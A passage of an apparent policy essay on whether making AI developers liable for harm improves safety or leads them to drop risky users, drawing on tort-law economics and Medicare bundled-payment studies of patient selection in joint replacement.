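# Making AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause: better safety or withdrawal from risky uses

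## How bearing the cost of harm changes what a firm does

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Economists have long seen the threat of lawsuits as a way to improve safety as well as compensate victims, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Legal scholars now disagree about how far this reasoning applies to AI developers, the companies that train AI models. Much of the harm they worry about is downstream harm, meaning injury or loss that occurs after a company has released a product or service. For example, a thief might use a coding model to break into someone's account, and the developer might learn of it months later or never.

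One proposal is to make developers internalize the harm their systems cause, meaning they would bear costs that otherwise fall on others. Each injury a developer prevented would then save it money. It could also save money by turning away the people and uses most likely to end in injury, but some of those people may need the system more than anyone. Both responses reduce what the developer pays, but only prevention keeps the service available to the people at risk. The case for making developers pay therefore rests largely on how much of each response it would produce. Hospitals, vaccine makers and oil drillers have faced similar pressure, and economists explained how it works well before AI companies existed.

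### Who keeps what is left over

A party in this position is called a residual claimant, a term from the theory of the firm. It keeps the revenue left over after all costs, so it gains or loses with every change in those costs. Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, explained the role through teamwork. When two workers load heavy cargo onto a truck together, nobody can tell from the full truck how much each lifted, so each can slack at the other's expense. Somebody has to watch them, but the watcher can slack too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the watcher keep whatever remains of the team's earnings after paying everybody else. Nobody then needs to watch the watcher for waste, because any waste reduces what the watcher keeps.

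A buyer can make an organization bear more of its own costs by changing how it pays. American hospitals once earned a fee for each day and each extra, such as the use of an operating room, so a sicker patient brought in more money. Since fiscal year 1984, Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older Americans, has paid them a lump sum per admission that depends on the diagnosis. Many hospitals receive the same set of prices, and, as *Effects of the Medicare Prospective Payment System on Hospital Cost Containment* explains, each hospital keeps any savings. Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider behavior under prospective reimbursement*, described the hospital as now bearing the marginal cost of treatment, which is the cost of each further day or test.

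Full liability would lead an AI developer to the same result in a different way. If the developer had to pay for every injury its models caused, its profit would be its subscription and usage fees minus its running costs and the cost of the harm, so preventing a dollar of harm would save it a dollar. *The case for AI liability*, by the legal scholar Weil (2025), centers on this argument. A developer that bears the full social cost of its systems will spend on precautions until another dollar spent prevents only a dollar of harm, without a regulator needing to know which precautions those are.

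As residual claimants, the hospital and the developer both bear only the gains and losses that pass through their accounts. A hospital that finds a reason not to admit a costly patient loses the fee but avoids a larger bill, and it doesn't bear the harm the patient suffers from going without a bed. Similarly, a developer whose model refuses a troubled user loses at most a subscription, even if the refusal harms the user.

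### How careful, and how much

The debate is mostly about two liability rules, which make the firm pay for different amounts of harm. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care. Negligence is the default for AI developers under US tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). Courts keep strict liability for special cases, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Some state courts might also treat AI systems as "products", which would then fall under separate rules that mix the two standards.

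*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), the classic comparison of the two rules, distinguishes the care level, how much one does to make an activity safe each time, from the activity level, how much of it one does. For a driver, care means speed and attention, and activity means miles driven. Suppose careful drivers still occasionally hit pedestrians. Under negligence, a careful driver never pays, so liability gives him no reason to consider pedestrians when deciding whether to drive. Under strict liability, he pays whenever he hits one, so he makes the trip only if it is worth more to him than the payment he should expect.

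Shavell's algebra is short. Let *x* be care and *y* the amount of activity, let *l(x)* be the expected loss to others per unit of activity, which falls as care rises, and let *a(x, y)* be the benefit to the injurer, net of the trouble of taking care. Society's gain is

*W = a(x, y) − y·l(x)*.

A strictly liable driver who takes care *x* and drives *y* miles pays victims their expected losses, *y·l(x)*. His own payoff then equals the social payoff, so the care and mileage that are best for him are also best overall. Under negligence, he takes exactly the care the court requires and owes nothing. He then keeps driving until another mile is worth nothing to him, though he should stop when its value just covers the expected loss it causes. If courts can use only negligence, they should require somewhat more care than would otherwise be ideal, because care is the only thing they can control and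 a more burdensome standard discourages some of the excess driving.

A firm's level of activity is how much it sells, and liability affects sales through the price. If taxi companies were strictly liable, they would raise fares to cover the expected cost of injuries to pedestrians, and people would take fewer rides. Under a negligence rule, fares would cover the cost of careful driving but not the harm from accidents that happen anyway, so people would take too many rides.

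This result assumes that victims can do little to protect themselves. Once pedestrians' own choices matter, no liability rule gets everything right, because the driver and the pedestrian would each have to bear the whole loss to drive or walk the right amount, and they cannot both bear it. Where a model helps a thief empty a stranger's bank account, the stranger's habits probably matter much less than the developer's decisions, so the simple case seems the better guide. It fits less well when the harm falls on the system's own users.

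Strict liability can also lead firms to take more care than negligence would. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under strict liability, the firm might replace the crane with a safer one because it would have to pay for the harm if the old one failed. Under negligence, it might keep the old crane, knowing that an injured person would struggle to prove that the firm clearly needed a new one. Much AI safety work raises the same problem of proof, because outsiders will often have little evidence about how much testing was enough or whether a different training method would have produced a safer model.

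How much this matters for AI depends on how narrowly courts interpret "reasonable care", and legal scholars disagree about how narrow that interpretation will be. Weil expects it to be narrow. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts likewise to ask whether an AI company used established safety practices, not whether it should have built that kind of system at all.

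Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), disputes this. Releasing a dangerous model can be described as either too much activity or too little care in releasing models, and he finds the second description more natural. Pennsylvania's supreme court accepted a similar claim in 2014, when it held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug it knows, or should know, to be too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also reports finding no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behavior; developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. His examples show that negligence can apply to the decision to release a product at all. They are weaker evidence that it applies to decisions about which customers to serve and how many, which is where the two rules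 differ in practice.

### Care, prices, selection, withdrawal

A firm that has to pay for harm can take more care, as with the crane. It can also raise its price, as the taxi companies do, and lose some customers. In Shavell's model this is the right outcome, since customers then pay what the service really costs. However, Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability on AI enterprises would raise the cost of insuring against injury so much that the rule could hurt the people it was meant to protect.

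A firm can also lower its expected costs through selection, which means choosing safer customers, patients or uses instead of serving the same ones more safely. The idea is best developed in health economics. Newhouse (1996), in *Reimbursing Health Plans and Health Providers*, starts from the fact that a health plan usually receives the same premium for every employee of a given company, though some have a chronic disease. Some members are therefore profitable and others are not, so the plan has an incentive to attract the profitable ones ("cream") and shed the rest ("dump"). It can shed costly members without expelling them, by serving them a little worse until they go elsewhere. If every plan does this, those members may find no plan that treats them properly.

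Newhouse finds that paying a health care provider a fixed price in advance makes it efficient, because it keeps whatever it doesn't spend. But a single fixed price for a mixed group of patients also gives the provider the strongest possible incentive to avoid those likely to cost the most. The older system of fees for each service gave doctors and hospitals little reason to avoid the sick but plenty of reason to overtreat them. One study that Newhouse cites found that, for three common procedures, between a sixth and a third of those performed did the patient no good or did harm. Newhouse concludes that neither extreme is likely to be best and that payers should mix the two.

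An AI developer can limit its liability by choosing which markets to serve. Ramakrishnan points out that some people who use consumer chatbots have mental health problems, so selling to the public plausibly carries much more liability than selling equally profitable services to businesses. Within a market, the developer can also train its model to refuse more kinds of questions.

Withdrawal is an extreme form of selection, in which a firm stops offering a product or use, or stops serving a place. Neither selection nor withdrawal is bad in itself. In Shavell's model, the right level of an activity can be zero, because its benefits are always smaller than the harm it does, even when everyone is careful. But good and bad withdrawals look the same from the outside.

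All these responses can lower a firm's costs for harm, so a fall in those costs is not, by itself, good evidence of which response occurred. Ellis and McGuire (1996) had to develop a method to separate similar effects at New Hampshire hospitals that treated psychiatric patients under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. After a change in payment, a hospital might treat the same patients less intensively, take different patients, or change its share of the market, and any of these could affect the average cost.

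### One price, two kinds of user

In an invented example, an AI company sells a service for 20 dollars a year to equal numbers of ordinary and high-risk users. The service is worth 100 dollars a year to each user. An ordinary user's account leads to 4 dollars of expected harm a year, or 1 dollar if the company spends 1 dollar on precautions. A high-risk user's account leads to 60 dollars of expected harm a year, or 25 dollars if the company spends 5 dollars on precautions. The example leaves out other costs.

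Society's net gain is the benefit minus the harm and the cost of precautions. The 20 dollars don't affect this total because they only move from the user to the company. With no liability, precautions only add to the company's costs, so it takes none. It serves every user, and the net gain from one user of each kind is 96 plus 40, or 136 dollars.

Under strict liability, the company spends 1 dollar on precautions for each ordinary user to save 3, and clears 18. A high-risk user now costs it 30 even with precautions but brings in only 20, so it drops the group. The gain to society falls to 98. Society is worse off than if the company paid for none of the harm, even though the company takes worthwhile precautions for everyone it still serves.

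A negligence rule does better here, provided courts judge correctly which precautions are reasonable. The company takes those precautions to escape liability, spending 5 dollars on each high-risk user and keeping 15. Both groups get the careful service, and the gain is 98 plus 70, or 168. Strict liability can reach the same figure if someone, presumably the government, pays the company 12 dollars a year for each high-risk user it serves, because revenue of 32 dollars then covers costs of 30. In health insurance, paying more for cases that are likely to cost more is called risk adjustment.

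Now suppose the service is worth only 25 dollars a year to a high-risk user. Even with precautions, harm and care cost 30 dollars, so serving each such user leaves society 5 dollars worse off.

| Rule | What the company does | Net gain if the service is worth 100 to high-risk users | Net gain if it is worth 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Serves both groups without precautions | 136 | 61 |
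| Strict liability | Serves ordinary users with precautions, drops the rest | 98 | 98 |
| Negligence, judged correctly | Serves both groups with precautions | 168 | 93 |
| Strict liability plus 12 dollars per high-risk user | Serves both groups with precautions | 168 | 93 |

Strict liability is now the best of the four rules, although the company behaves the same way in both versions of the example. It drops the high-risk users because they bring in 20 dollars of revenue and 30 dollars of cost, and it ignores the value of the service to them. An English court defended this test in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), reasoning that if the owner's earnings from a dangerous machine will not pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without the machine. That is right when earnings are a fair measure of what the machine is worth to people, but in the first version of the example they leave out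 80 of the 100 dollars of value. Value that a firm creates for others without being paid for it is an external benefit. The main dispute over AI that answers medical questions is how much weight this benefit should have in the choice of rule.

Negligence and the 12-dollar payment go wrong in the second version for a related reason. A court that asks only about precautions would find that the company had been careful, and the payment depends on the type of user, not on how much the user benefits from the service. Under Ramakrishnan's broader view, a court could find it unreasonable to serve the group at all, and the company would then stop, for a gain of 98. But the court would have to know whether the service was worth 25 or 100 to those users, and so would whoever sets the payment.

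The result also depends on the company charging everyone the same price. If it could charge high-risk users 30 dollars, they would pay when the service was worth 100 dollars to them and leave when it was worth 25, and strict liability would give the best outcome in both cases. Shavell's taxi fare works the same way. The company could instead charge everyone 30 dollars, but a rival that served only ordinary users could then undercut it.

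The result also depends on the company being able to tell its users apart. One ordinary and one high-risk user together bring in 40 dollars and cost 32, so a strictly liable company could keep both and make 8. It drops the high-risk user because it makes 18 without them. A company that could not identify the groups would have to serve both or neither. Even if it had to spend 5 dollars on every user, and the extra spending did not help the ordinary ones, it would take in 40 and pay out 36, so it would stay in business. Better information about users should help a company direct its precautions, but it also helps the company identify which users to drop.

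Finally, the example assumes that the harm falls on strangers or on users who don't know their own risk. If users bore the harm and knew its size, the choice of rule would hardly matter. High-risk users would go to whichever company took the precautions, since 5 dollars of care would spare them 35 dollars of harm. Users for whom the service was worth only 25 dollars would not pay 20 for it if it also did them 25 dollars of damage. Shavell gives the example of food poisoning. Diners who know how risky each restaurant is will avoid the dirty ones without any help from the courts. But if they know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans up its kitchen cannot charge more for it, so kitchens stay dirty. Users of AI systems are probably closer to the diners who know only the average risk.

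Strict liability removes the need for diners to know the risk, because it compensates them for harm. Shavell limits this claim to losses that money can compensate for, which excludes death. The argument also holds only if the firm can pay what it owes, and many oil drillers could not.

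## Hip and knee replacements under Medicare's bundled payments

In April 2016, Medicare began holding hospitals responsible for the cost of their patients' recovery from hip and knee replacements, operations that had cost it $10.7 billion in 2014. Hospitals could afford this because Medicare was already paying them and capped their losses. The program was called the Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement model. Medicare picked the participating cities at random and required nearly all hospitals there to join, so researchers could compare those cities with similar ones that weren't picked. Few other policies that make providers pay for later costs have had such a good test.

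### One price for the operation and the next 90 days

Since the 1980s, Medicare had paid hospitals a lump sum for each admission that covered only the hospital stay. It paid separately for the surgeon, nursing facilities, follow-up visits and wheelchair rentals. A hospital could send a patient to a nursing facility for three weeks without paying for any of that care.

The new model was a bundled payment, which sets one fixed price for a whole episode of care and makes the provider bear any cost above it. The episode ran from admission until 90 days after discharge. Surgeons and nursing facilities went on billing Medicare as before, and at the end of the year Medicare compared their claims with the hospital's target price. In *Voluntary Regulation*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021) write the settlement per patient as *b − y*, where *b* is the target price and *y* is the average claims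 per patient. Medicare pays the hospital this amount, or collects the difference if claims exceed the target, which makes the hospital the residual claimant for the whole episode. With a target of 25,000 dollars, a hospital whose claims average 24,000 earns 1,000 per patient. A patient who returns with an infected joint and adds 15,000 in claims costs the hospital 15,000.

Medicare tried to set the target slightly below what an episode would have cost under the old system. It averaged three earlier years of claims from the hospital and its region, then subtracted a small discount. Regional claims made up a third of the average in 2016 and 2017, two-thirds in 2018 and all of it from 2019. Hospitals owed nothing for 2016, and Medicare capped their losses at 5 percent of their target payments in 2017, rising to 20 percent by 2019. To discourage skimping on care, Medicare paid bonuses only to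 hospitals that met a quality threshold.

The weak point was risk adjustment. Each hospital had only four target prices, which depended on whether the patient had broken a hip or planned the surgery, and on whether he or she had a major complication or serious second illness during the stay. Kim, Meath and colleagues (2019) point out in *Association of the Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment With Joint Replacement Outcomes* that the targets took no account of poverty or of how sick a patient already was. A knee patient with diabetes and nobody at home therefore had the same target price as a healthy patient with a retired spouse, though patients without help at home are more likely to need weeks in a nursing facility. This gave hospitals a reason to avoid expensive patients, much as the invented company had a reason to avoid high-risk users when it charged all users one price.

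To choose the cities, Medicare started from 388 metropolitan areas and left out 192 because they had few joint replacements or because many of their hospitals had joined an earlier, voluntary bundling program. It sorted the other 196 into eight groups by population and past spending and picked areas at random within each group, with higher odds in the groups with higher spending. After a late change to the exclusion rules, 67 areas with more than 700 hospitals had to take part, and 104 areas served as controls.

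### Fewer nursing facilities, modest savings

The clearest change was in where patients went after surgery. Kim, Meath and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Medicare Mandatory Bundled Payment System for Hip and Knee Joint Replacement*, compared changes in treated and control areas across 747,098 operations between 2013 and 2017. The program reduced the share of patients who went from the hospital to a nursing facility or similar institution by 2.5 percentage points for White patients (from 46.2 percent), 4.3 points for Hispanic patients, and 6.0 points for Black patients (from 59.5 percent).

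Hospitals everywhere were already sending more patients home, so the program's effect has to be measured against the control areas. Among White patients, the share discharged to institutions fell by 12.8 percentage points in the treated areas and by 10.5 points in the control areas. Looking only at the participating hospitals would have made this effect seem about five times as large as it was.

Kim and colleagues estimate that spending on White patients fell by 439 dollars an episode, or 1.7 percent. Their estimates for Black and Hispanic patients were similar in size but too imprecise to rule out no change. Their 2019 study, which used a somewhat different sample of 1,165 hospitals, found savings of 851 dollars at the quarter of hospitals with the most joint replacement patients enrolled in both Medicare and Medicaid, and 567 dollars at the rest, but the difference was not significant.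 Roughly nine-tenths of the savings in each group came from institutional care after discharge. Einav and colleagues estimate a smaller saving, about 250 dollars on an episode that would otherwise have cost about 25,000. The program therefore reduced spending on care, probably by 1 to 2 percent for most patients, but Einav and colleagues found no real effect on government spending once they counted the bonuses and penalties.

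Patients do not seem to have suffered in ways that appear in claims. Neither of Kim and colleagues' studies found a significant change in complications, emergency visits or deaths. But claims leave out a good deal. If a patient goes home instead of to a nursing facility and a daughter takes two weeks off work to help, the family bears that cost, not the hospital. Some of the measured saving may be a cost that shifted again, this time to families.

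Readmissions among Black patients fell by 3.1 percentage points, from 21.8 percent, which Kim and colleagues count as a benefit of the program. They may well be right, but a hospital that operates on fewer frail patients will also have fewer readmissions, and the main analysis did not adjust for patients' other illnesses. To tell whether care improved or hospitals selected healthier patients, one has to know whether the same kinds of people were still getting the operation.

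### Who was on the operating table

*So Far, Bundled Payments Not Affecting Patient Selection for Joint Replacement* (Schmitz, 2020) reports that Humbyrd and colleagues found no significant change in patients' race, Medicaid coverage, smoking, obesity, diabetes or a general index of illness after the program began. Many people had expected hospitals to take the healthiest patients ("cherry-picking") and turn away the sickest ("lemon-dropping"). The 2020 study compared patients who had surgery from April to December 2015 with patients from the same months of 2016, after the program had started. Its matched sample had 12,388 operations in 40 areas covered by the program and 20,288 in 115 areas outside it.

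This is fairly good evidence that difficult patients were not suddenly turned away, but it covers only the first nine months. Lum (2024), in *The Impact of Bundled Payment Initiatives in Orthopedic Surgery Access to Care*, objects that a knee replacement can take months to plan. Many people who had surgery in 2016 had been scheduled before the new payment rules applied.

Humbyrd and colleagues also checked 1,549 partial hip replacements, which they treated as outside the bundle, because they suspected that some surgeons were choosing the partial operation for less healthy patients to keep them out of the program. Schmitz describes the partial-replacement patients in areas covered by the program as sicker than those who had full replacements. That would be unsurprising, since surgeons often use partial replacements for frail people with broken hips. Wolters Kluwer's *Bundled payments have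 not led to 'cherry-picking' of patients for joint replacement* (2020), a press release, describes a small rise in illness among the partial-replacement patients after the program began. Only a rise over time would suggest that surgeons were responding to the payment.

Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Is There An Association Between Bundled Payments and "Cherry Picking"*, reviewed ten studies of this kind, covering both mandatory and voluntary programs. Six found some difference in the mix of patients who had surgery, mostly of about one percentage point or less. The share of patients on both Medicare and Medicaid fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points in the studies that found a drop. The share with disabilities was 0.6 points lower in one study, and the share who had recently stayed in a nursing facility was about half a point lower in two. Bernstein and colleagues rate the overall quality of the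 evidence as low.

A drop in operations isn't necessarily bad. Surgeons who have to think about complications may stop operating on people who were likely to do poorly, and some of those people may be better off without surgery. But the same pressure could lead surgeons to refuse people who would have done well, and to operate too readily on healthy people who didn't need it. The claims data in these studies can't separate these effects.

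### The patients who never got there

Humbyrd and colleagues, like the researchers in the review, studied only people who had surgery, so their data leave out any patient whom a surgeon talked out of it. Suppose a hospital operates on 1,000 healthy patients and 100 sick ones, and then turns away ten of the sick. The sick patients' share of operations falls from 9.1 to 8.3 percent, less than one percentage point, although one sick patient in ten has lost the operation. If the hospital also turned away a tenth of the healthy patients, the mix would not change.

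A better method is to start with everyone who might need a new joint. *Association of the Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model With Disparities* (Thirukumaran, Kim and colleagues, 2021) did this with about 9.1 million Medicare patients with arthritis in the 67 treated and 104 control areas. It compared 2013 to 2015 with 2017, and left out hip fractures because hospitals are unlikely to turn away emergencies. It found the following changes for planned knee replacements.

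| Patients with arthritis | Had a knee replacement each year before the program, treated areas | Change due to the program, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, not on Medicaid | 2.28% | +0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| White, on Medicaid | 0.77% | +0.11 | 0.004 to 0.21 |
| Black, not on Medicaid | 1.65% | −0.15 | −0.29 to −0.01 |
| Black, on Medicaid | 0.74% | −0.18 | −0.34 to −0.01 |
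| Hispanic, not on Medicaid | 1.30% | +0.05 | −0.55 to 0.66 |
| Hispanic, on Medicaid | 0.90% | +0.32 | −0.001 to 0.64 |

Thirukumaran and colleagues estimate that Black patients on Medicaid had 134 fewer knee replacements than they would have had without bundled payments, a drop of 18.7 percent. Black patients not on Medicaid had 163 fewer, a drop of 6.8 percent. The researchers found no sign that these patients were having the surgery in other cities instead. The racial gap did not widen for hip replacements. The researchers suggest the difference arises because knee patients recover more slowly and more often need rehabilitation in an institution, so they pose a bigger financial risk to the hospital.

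The pattern fits avoidance, but not perfectly. The confidence intervals for Black patients only just exclude zero. In the treated areas, the knee replacement rate for Black patients not on Medicaid barely changed after the program began (from 1.65 percent to 1.63), and most of the estimated loss comes from a rise in the control areas. Hospitals avoiding costly patients should also have avoided Hispanic patients on Medicaid, who have high average needs, but that group's estimated rate rose, though not significantly.

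Dementia should be an even stronger test, because people with dementia are at higher risk of complications and often need more care after surgery. In *Association of Medicare Mandatory Bundled Payment Reform With Joint Replacement Surgery Use*, Thirukumaran, Ricciardi and colleagues (2022) ran a similar analysis on 9.6 million people with arthritis, about a fifth of whom had dementia. Hip replacements fell by 0.07 points both for people with dementia and for those without, so the gap between them did not widen. Knee replacements did not change significantly for either group. In a narrower comparison that counted only dementia diagnosed within the past year, the gap in knee replacements widened by 0.09 points. The researchers treat that result only as a lead for further research.

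The hip result looks less reassuring as a proportion. Before the program, 0.38 percent of people with dementia had a hip replacement each year, against 1.17 percent of people without it, so the same fall of 0.07 points is about 18 percent of the rate for people with dementia and 6 percent of the rate for people without it. The estimate for dementia patients is imprecise, though. A more basic problem is that the 2021 study found that hip replacements rose by 0.05 points for White patients not on Medicaid, who made up nearly four-fifths of its patients, while the 2022 study found a fall of 0.07 points for nearly everybody in the same areas and years. Effects this small seem to depend partly on how researchers model the trends that were under way before 2016.

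*Hospital–Physician Integration and the Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Program* (Post, Harris and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger drop in surgery. It uses data on 174,865 new diagnoses of hip or knee arthritis between 2016 and 2022, in patients who had seen an orthopedist. Patients in areas covered by the program were 1.9 percentage points less likely to have a joint replaced within a year. About 13 percent of the whole sample had a replacement, so this is about 15 percent fewer operations. The same patients saw their orthopedists slightly more often, which suggests that doctors were treating the arthritis without surgery rather than turning patients away.

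There are good reasons to doubt the 15 percent figure, which would make withdrawal the program's main effect. Post and colleagues' sample starts in 2016, so they can't check whether the treated and control areas already differed. Thirukumaran and colleagues' first study shows that they did. In 2013, three years before the program began, people with arthritis in the treated areas had about 8 percent fewer hip and knee replacements than those in the control areas. Post and colleagues also used only the 34 treated areas where the program stayed mandatory throughout. Of the patients there, 45 percent lived in the Northeast, compared with 21 percent in the control areas. They adjusted for region, but only in four broad blocks. A good part of the 15 percent may therefore be unrelated to the payment.

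Post and colleagues did have a clean test for another kind of avoidance. From 2018 until October 2021, Medicare left outpatient knee replacements out of the bundle, so a hospital could escape the target price by not admitting the patient. Patients in the treated areas were 4.6 percentage points less likely to have outpatient knee surgery, contrary to what the researchers expected, possibly in part because fewer hospitals there were set up for it.

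On average, avoidance was small. The early randomized evaluations that Einav and colleagues rely on found no change in the number or mix of patients. Thirukumaran and colleagues found a loss of roughly 300 knee replacements, compared with about 40,000 a year in the treated areas. But those losses were concentrated among people who were already getting few operations. Black patients on Medicaid had knee replacements at about a third of the rate of White patients not on Medicaid, so it is hard to argue that hospitals were only cutting excess surgery. The claims don't record how severe patients' arthritis was, so we can't tell how many of the lost operations would have been worth doing.

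### Hospitals that could leave

Toward the end of the second year, Medicare announced that participation would become voluntary in 33 of the 67 areas, and about three-quarters of the affected hospitals left. Because all of them had taken part for two years, Einav and colleagues could estimate how much the hospitals that stayed and those that left had each responded to the payment. Studies of purely voluntary programs can't do this.

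Einav and colleagues distinguish two reasons a hospital might stay in a voluntary program. Under "selection on levels", it stays because its patients already cost less than its target price, so it collects a bonus without changing anything. Under "selection on slopes", it stays because it is good at cutting costs when it has an incentive to. Medicare would prefer to attract the second kind of hospital, because bonuses to the first kind don't lead to any cost cutting.

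Suppose two hospitals both have a target of 25,000 dollars per episode. One has always cost 22,000 and would change nothing. The other has always cost 29,000 and could cut that to 28,000. The cheap hospital stays in the program because it gains 3,000 a patient, and the expensive one leaves because it would lose 3,000. Medicare then pays the cheap hospital 3,000 dollars extra per patient for care it was already getting, and the expensive hospital has no reason to make its 1,000 dollar cut.

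The average hospital cut claims by about $250 an episode, but usual claims varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of about $5,000, and the target prices fell far short of capturing that variation. A hospital's decision to stay in the voluntary program therefore depended mainly on how its usual claims compared with its target price, although hospitals that had made larger cuts were also somewhat more likely to stay. Einav and colleagues still estimate that the voluntary version was slightly better for society than the old payment system, but find that better-designed prices would have wasted less money on bonuses.

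A study summarized by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, differs on one point. It found that the hospitals that had saved the most per episode were more likely to drop out, and so were the most expensive ones. Both accounts could be partly right if expensive hospitals had the most to cut and still ended up above a target based on their region. The study also found that the early savings later disappeared, and it describes a tradeoff in setting the target. A target based on a hospital's own past spending gives it less reason to save, presumably because savings now would lower its later target. A regional target removes that problem but makes it easier to predict which hospitals will gain or lose, and so which should leave.

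Hospitals with many poor patients were among those likely to lose under the program. Kim and colleagues calculated in 2019 how much a hospital had to cut from its past spending to earn a bonus. In the first two years, hospitals with the most Medicaid patients needed to cut between $887 and $2,231 per episode, depending on the type of patient, while the others needed to cut between $89 and $215. By the fifth year, when targets were to be based entirely on regional spending, the required cut for hip fractures with major complications would have been $6,694 at hospitals with the most Medicaid patients and $644 at the others. Hospitals with many Medicaid patients were more likely than others to leave the program when they could.

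Whether the target was unfair to hospitals that serve the poor depends on why they cost more. If they were badly run, a regional price put pressure on the right hospitals. If their patients had worse health and less help at home, it penalized them for the people they served. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing these hospitals only with each other, as Medicare already does when it penalizes hospitals for readmissions. That would protect them, but it would also ease the pressure on any that were wasteful. Adjusting the price directly for patients' poverty would involve the same tradeoff.

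The lesson probably applies to AI liability too. If developers could choose between paying for all harm and staying under ordinary negligence rules, those expecting few claims would sign up first, and their participation would be little evidence of whether the rule made anyone safer.

### Volunteers, surgeons and TEAM

Medicare has run much larger bundling programs that were voluntary from the start, and the evidence of patient selection is somewhat stronger there. The first big one, Bundled Payments for Care Improvement, began in 2013. An early study of it by Navathe and colleagues, described in the Commonwealth Fund's *Bundled Payment Program Does Not Drive Hospitals to Perform More Procedures*, found no significant rise in joint surgery and generally no shift toward easier patients. A later study, which Navathe also co-wrote, found that spending on joint replacements fell by 1.6 percent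 over three years and that patient selection drove 27 percent of the savings, according to *Bundled Payment*, published by HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers. Navathe said that savings of that kind "are not real cost savings". The small size of the savings helps reconcile the two results, since a change in patients worth around half a percent of an episode's cost is enough to make up a quarter of them. Medicare adjusted prices in that program only for the diagnosis group, as HFMA's *Limited BPCI savings seen with joint replacement bundles* notes, so even a slightly healthier group of patients would have looked like a saving.

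In the program's successor, which started in October 2018, physician groups, rather than hospitals, were responsible for most joint replacements. Crowley, Kilaru and colleagues (2025), in *Physician and Hospital Performance in Medicare's Updated Bundled-Payment Model for Joint Replacement*, studied 846,529 patients and matched each participating doctor and hospital with similar ones outside the program. Spending per episode fell by $855 (3.1 percent) for patients of participating physician groups and by $613 (2.2 percent) at participating hospitals. Deaths, readmissions and complications did not change.

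The doctors' patients changed slightly. The share who had been in hospital in the previous year fell by 1.5 percentage points compared with other doctors' patients, while the share who had been in a nursing facility rose by 0.2 points. Participating hospitals showed no significant change in either. Crowley and colleagues conclude that patient selection may explain part of the physician groups' savings, but they can't say how much. The difference between doctors and hospitals is roughly what one would expect if surgeons can choose patients more easily, since they see the patient and recommend the operation.

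Hospitals have much less choice about patients who arrive with pneumonia or a heart attack. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Association between Bundled Payment Participation and Changes in Medical Episode Outcomes*, studied 471,421 patients with these and two other conditions, at hospitals inside and outside the first voluntary program. At participating hospitals, nursing facility stays shortened by 0.8 days more for patients over 85 than for younger ones, and by 0.4 days more for frail patients than for others. Readmissions did not rise more for these patients. Hospitals can save the most on costly patients, so a hospital that can't easily refuse them has a reason to work on their care. Disabled patients' stays became longer relative to others', which Liao and colleagues think may mean that hospitals were protecting them from going home too early.

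Lower spending per episode may not save Medicare money, because Medicare then has to pay the bonuses. Crowley and colleagues did not try to measure the net result, but a 2026 analysis in *Health Affairs* found that the successor program lost Medicare money overall. Einav and colleagues' account of selection on levels would predict this loss when participation is voluntary.

In January 2026, Medicare made bundled payments mandatory again with the Transforming Episode Accountability Model, or TEAM. It covers joint replacement and four other kinds of surgery, and more than 700 hospitals in a quarter of the country's markets have to take part. Hospitals are responsible for costs for 30 days after discharge instead of 90. Crowley and colleagues found that most of the savings in the voluntary program came within the first 30 days, so the shorter period may not reduce savings much, but hospitals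 will no longer bear the cost of problems that appear in the second or third month. Physician groups cannot join TEAM, but a hospital can share its bonus with the surgeon, who usually decides whether a patient gets the operation.

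## Bonuses and public scores for individual doctors

New Jersey hospitals tried sharing their savings with doctors long before TEAM. Doctors billed Medicare separately, so the hospital paid for an extra scan out of its lump sum, and the doctor who ordered it paid nothing. Federal law generally forbids hospitals from paying doctors to cut back on Medicare patients' care, but Medicare usually waives the ban for its experiments. In July 2009, twelve hospitals began paying doctors bonuses for cheaper admissions, in a program the New Jersey Hospital Association designed and called gainsharing.

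About 1,300 doctors took part. The program had no penalties, but according to the trade article *Gainsharing program alters physician behavior*, as many doctors hesitated as signed up at once because they didn't believe this. The bonus gave doctors a small share of the hospital's savings and no share of its losses.

### Which patient, which hospital

The bonus formula was meant to account for how sick each patient was. It sorted admissions by diagnosis and four levels of severity, and set a maximum bonus for each combination. The maximum was a tenth of the average gap between what such admissions had cost across the state in 2007 and the 25th percentile of those costs. If the average gap was 5,000 dollars, a doctor could earn up to 500 dollars, and earned more of it the less the hospital spent on that patient.

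The maximum bonus averaged $702 for surgical patients and $444 for others. For comparison, Medicare paid doctors about $676 in 2012 to repair a knee ligament. The largest bonuses were for the diagnoses whose costs varied most, on the theory that variation is a sign of waste. But costs also vary because some patients with a given diagnosis are much sicker than others. When differences in sickness cause the variation, the largest bonuses are for the diagnoses where a doctor can most easily find a patient who costs little to treat.

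Alexander (2020), in *How Do Doctors Respond to Incentives?*, studied what doctors did with this opportunity. Doctors could earn bonuses only for patients admitted to participating hospitals, so they could respond by treating patients more cheaply, admitting different patients, or sending patients to a different hospital. The average doctor in the data worked at 2.3 hospitals, and 37 percent worked at both participating and non-participating ones.

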